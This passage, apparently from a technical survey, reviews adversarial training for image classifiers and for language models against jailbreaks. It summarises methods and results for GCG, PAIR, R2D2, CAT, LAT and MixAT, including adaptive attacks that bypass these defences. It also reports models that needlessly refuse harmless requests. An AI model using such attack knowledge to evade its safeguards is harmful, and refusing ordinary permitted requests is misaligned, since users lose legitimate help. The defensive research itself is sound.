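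Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could make attacks easier, because every published robust network is also a good tool for attackers. But if a network withstands every change of up to 8/255 on half of all images, no attack at that budget can lower its accuracy below 50%, wherever the attack comes from. Their budget of 16/255 is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The finding matters most for attackers who lack access to the target, and for budgets beyond those at which the target is robust.

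Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network are a weak test of a robust one, as the 48.1% shows, so testers who use transferred attacks should make them on robust networks. Ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its examples from other networks, might also benefit if those networks were robust.

### Whether anyone can measure robustness to every unseen attack

Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know and that leaves the true label unchanged, as judged by a person or a perfect labeller. Taken literally, this definition makes robustness all or nothing. If an attacker may make any change that preserves the label, they can turn one picture of a cat into any other picture of a cat. If the network misclassifies even one possible cat picture, that picture counts as a successful attack on every cat picture in the test set. The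 network would therefore be robust only if it classified every recognisable picture correctly, and achieving that is a much older and larger problem than adversarial examples.

A usable measure therefore has to limit the changes. Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as an average over attacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,A}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Here A is an attack drawn from some distribution, and S_A(x) is the set of images A can make from x. The term in brackets is 1 if the network f labels all the images in this set correctly and 0 otherwise. The distribution of A is hard to choose because nobody knows which attacks people will use or how often. Kaufmann and colleagues weight their eight main attacks equally.

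The choice of attacks can change which model ranks higher. DINOv2 has an average accuracy of 27.7% over the eight attacks, compared with 25.8% for the smaller, adversarially trained transformer. On "kaleidoscope", which covers the image with coloured shapes, DINOv2 scores 46.2% and the smaller model 8.1%. Without that attack, the smaller model would lead by 28.3% to 25.1%.

Using the worst result instead of the average requires no weights and suits a security setting, where an attacker will look for the weakest point. But the worst result depends entirely on the strongest attack in the set, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Like robust accuracy under a single threat model, it is an upper bound. Here, however, no certificate could supply a lower bound, because nobody can state the full set of changes.

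Once a benchmark is published, developers can also train on its attacks or tune their methods to them, and the attacks are then no longer unseen. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six test attacks, and Kaufmann and colleagues reserve the eleven attacks outside the main test for tuning. A claim about unseen attacks is therefore easiest to judge when it comes with a list of the attacks and their sizes, a separate result for each, and a statement of which ones the developers used while designing the defence.

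## Adversarial training of language models

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, an attacker words the request so that the model answers it anyway. Developers can train against jailbreaks with the same min-max objective they use for images, but nearly every part of it is harder to carry out on text.

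An attacker can change a pixel slightly, for example by 8/255, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token sequences, too many to try. Text also has no norm that defines which changes are allowed. An altered image has to stay close to the original so that its label remains correct, whereas a jailbreak can have any length or wording. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer wants a harmless answer whatever the prompt.

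Testing a model's robustness also requires judging whether its answers are harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that under older measures, which looked for set phrases, the length of the answers alone could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. Automatic judges make mistakes too. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that in some cases most of the attacks their judge counted as successes may have been false positives.

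### A filter trained on human attacks

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, avoided some of these problems by choosing a narrow task and using human attackers. One language model generated the next sentence of a story from the previous three. A second, smaller model, the filter, was meant to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury. Paid contractors decided what counted as an injury, and a failure was an injury that the filter let through.

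They trained the filter on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then on three rounds of attacks. Contractors first wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed. Another language model then paraphrased these examples. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

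The filter used a very strict threshold, rejecting anything that scored above about 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this hardly mattered because the story model could generate another. Readers preferred the filtered stories 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. By contrast, when a chat model refuses a harmless question, the user is left without an answer.

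On ordinary story excerpts, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so this test could not have detected even a large improvement. The time contractors needed to find a new failure was more informative. It rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

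Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training had made the filter more robust to attacks like those it had trained on but had not eliminated failures. The remaining failures seemed less blatant, with injuries implied more often than described. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. Doubling the attacker's time is progress, but needing 26 minutes would not stop a motivated attacker.

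### Optimised text in the training loop

Human attackers are too slow to attack a model again after every training update. Mazeika and colleagues automated the attacks in R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which they introduced with HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. R2D2 trains a model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a string of tokens to the request and uses gradients to choose which token swaps to try.

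One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics card. Running eight new attacks for each of 500 updates would take over 1,300 card-hours. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each update it draws eight, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, and trains on the result. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run took 16 hours on eight cards, or 128 card-hours. R2D2 reuses old attacks, as Free-AT does, but it reuses each one on the prompt it came from.

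The training loss has three parts:

$$-\ln\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\ln p(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{chat}}$$

Here x is the attacked prompt, t is the harmful answer the attack is meant to elicit, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term trains the model to make t less likely, and the second trains it to make r more likely. The last term is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which should keep the model from refusing everything.

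GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for its 13B version. Because these are different models, the figures don't isolate the effect of R2D2. The R2D2 model was more robust to every attack than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without R2D2, but it improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model rewords the request. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training may need several different attacks, much as Tramèr and Boneh had found for image perturbations bounded by different norms.

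They also judged that the model had kept its general ability, since it scored 6.0 on a conversation test where a comparable model scored 6.5. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a much larger drawback. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but accepted a politer version, and it also answered harmful requests when they were politely worded. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse that style as much as the content.

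Earlier tests had missed this because researchers usually tested safety with the chat template (the fixed markers that show a model where the user's turn begins and ends) and knowledge without it. They were in effect testing the model in two different modes, and real users can't switch modes between questions.

### Attacking the embeddings instead of the words

Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training (CAT) adds a change δ to the embeddings of a harmful prompt, with its ℓ2 size limited to between 5% and 10% of a typical embedding. The altered embeddings usually match no real text. The objective is

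$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*})+\ln p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{*})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{useful}}\big[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where y in the first part is a refusal, ŷ is the harmful answer, and δ* is the allowed change that makes ŷ most likely. The last part averages over ordinary questions and good answers.

The loss term for the harmful answer has no lower bound. Each tenfold cut in the answer's probability, such as from 1% to 0.1%, lowers the loss by 2.3. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs, so that training gains little by lowering the probability further. They also tried R2D2's version of the term, which has a lower bound, but it gave a much worse balance between safety and usefulness. Hu and colleagues later dropped the cut-offs and reported better robustness.

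A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary questions in its training data. It measures how much more strongly the trained model prefers the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model does, and trains toward a fixed gap between the two. Widening the gap beyond this target raises the loss.

Each CAT or CAPO attack takes ten steps, or 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 passes for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that the whole R2D2 run takes 299 times as much compute as CAPO. They assumed 2,000 R2D2 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues reported 500. That change by itself would lower the ratio to about 75, which is still a large saving for CAPO.

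Robustness to altered embeddings carried over to real text to a considerable extent, which was the main question tested. CAT lowered the average success rate of three text attacks on every model tested. A control run of CAPO without attacks brought no gain, so the training attacks were responsible. A single full-size attack step worked about as well as ten but had a slightly worse effect on usefulness.

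Some of the evidence comes from very small samples. A Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO withstood every attack, but it was tested on only 40 harmful requests, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies only about four data points.

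### Attacking the internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the model, to the activations in its middle layers. Sheshadri and colleagues were responding to evidence that ordinary fine-tuning hides harmful abilities without removing them. They hoped that attacking the activations would reach these abilities more directly, because a model represents more abstract features there.

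Their version is targeted. The attack uses PGD to alter the activations at four layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, until the harmful answer becomes likely. It changes only the positions that belong to the prompt. The model then learns to refuse despite the altered activations. For their tests against jailbreaks, they combined this with attacks on the embeddings. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, with plain refusal training as a control:

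| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success of PAIR (rewording by another model) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training without any attack accounts for most of the improvement in the first and third rows. The adversarial part matters most against PAIR, where refusal training alone made the model worse.

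The method took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. But R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU-hours as the method, so counting passes exaggerates the saving.

### Needless refusals and the worst of several attacks

Comparing these methods fairly requires the same model, the same attacks and a proper test for needless refusals. *MixAT* (2025) provides most of this. It counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds, the same rule that testers use for images. It measures needless refusals with Xhonneux and colleagues' 40 blunt but harmless requests, and with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B:

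| Training | Blunt requests answered | XSTest answered | GCG succeeds | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 30.0% | 33.6% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 97.5% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| LAT | 95.0% | 93.2% | 45.0% | 97.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 97.5% | 94.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

R2D2 completely stopped the attack used in its training. The seven attacks succeeded 21% of the time on average, but at least one of them worked on 77.5% of the requests. The model refused two thirds of the harmless questions in XSTest, yet its MMLU score was almost unchanged (56.1%, compared with 56.2% without the defence), so evaluations need to count refusals as well as test knowledge.

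*MixAT* first rewords a harmful request and then applies CAT's embedding attack to the new wording. This covers large changes of phrasing and the small changes around each phrasing. Each part does much worse alone, because training only on reworded requests leaves the model open to GCG, and CAT leaves it open to rewording.

MixAT also makes models refuse more harmless requests, though the size of the effect varies between models. On Llama 3 8B, the MixAT model answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 63.6% for a released LAT model and 98.0% for the undefended one. The 99.8% that Sheshadri and colleagues measured came from an easier set of harmless requests. The table may also understate LAT's robustness, because the LAT model it lists for Zephyr seems to be a retrained version. On Llama 3, where both versions were available, at least one attack succeeded on 40.0%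 of requests against the released LAT model and 67.5% against the retrained one.

Research groups can even get opposite results for the same models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. The differences are too large to be chance, even with about 40 requests. PAIR uses another language model to write its attacks, so its strength probably depends on that model and its settings, and a success rate reported without those details is hard to interpret.

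### Broader training data

Hu and colleagues argue that most methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but use too few prompts. Trained models can withstand an elaborate optimised attack and still fail when someone translates a request or changes its tense. Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more data suggests the same problem.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, resembles training on generated images for CIFAR-10. A diffusion language model can fill in any part of a text, so they give it a harmful answer and have it generate prompts that could have produced that answer. They sample 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 that work best against the target model, and run CAT on those.

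Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds M and the distributions of generated and real prompts differ by at most ε in total variation distance, then the average worst-case loss on the two differs by at most 2Mε. With M = 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1. But nobody can measure ε for all of natural language, and keeping the 16 best prompts changes the distribution that the theorem is about. Support for the method therefore has to come from experiments, in which they report considerably better robustness than earlier methods.

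*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that LAT's training attacks cover too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. It removes the fixed harmful answer from the attack and reports better robustness without excessive refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their own untargeted attacks did about as well as targeted ones in some tests and much worse in others, so the new result needs checking against many kinds of attack.

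Another way to get varied attacks is to have a model generate them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both attacker and defender, while a second model scores the answers. They report safety improvements of up to 95% across 14 benchmarks. In theory, the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. That guarantee depends on how accurately the second model scores safety, and it doesn't cover training runs that stop short of equilibrium.

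### Model size and attacks left out of training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied adversarial training across models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. They used classification tasks such as spotting spam, which let them measure an attack's success without a judge. In each round, they attacked 200 more examples and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

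Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round took more. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another one-fiftieth its size. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports the same for seven models of 3 to 14 billion weights, and adds that their ranking depends on how one measures success.

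Howe and colleagues then tested attacks that the models had not seen in training. Training against GCG, which added its tokens at the end of the text, also protected models of every size against a weaker attack that added tokens in the same place. When they moved the added tokens to a point 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When they moved the tokens to the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

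Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. On a logarithmic plot of the attacker's computation against the defender's, at a fixed 2% attack success rate, the slope was below 1 for every model. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the computation used for training would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much. Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, so defence might eventually require less computation than attack, though this is an extrapolation from classifiers trained with a slow attack. They note that embedding or latent attacks could improve the defender's position.

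### Re-tests, and which lessons carried over

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Image defences had earlier failed in the same way. The 15% in the *MixAT* results was measured with a fixed set of attacks, so an adaptive attack may well do better.

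The lessons about testing apply to language models almost unchanged. Scoring each request by its worst result exposed weaknesses that averages had hidden, and the results for R2D2 show again that robustness to the training attack is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. The trade-off between robustness and usefulness also remains. It now appears as needless refusals, which are harder to notice because the usual benchmarks don't measure them.

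Approximate attacks that take little compute were good enough for training language models, as they were for image classifiers. But the limit on the size of the attack means much less for language models. For an image classifier, a limit of 8/255 defines both the training attack and the claim that testers check. For a language model, a limit on embedding changes is only a training setting, which Hu and colleagues set to infinity to have one less value to tune. Real attackers type text rather than change embeddings, so no test within a limit on embedding changes can establish how safe the model is.
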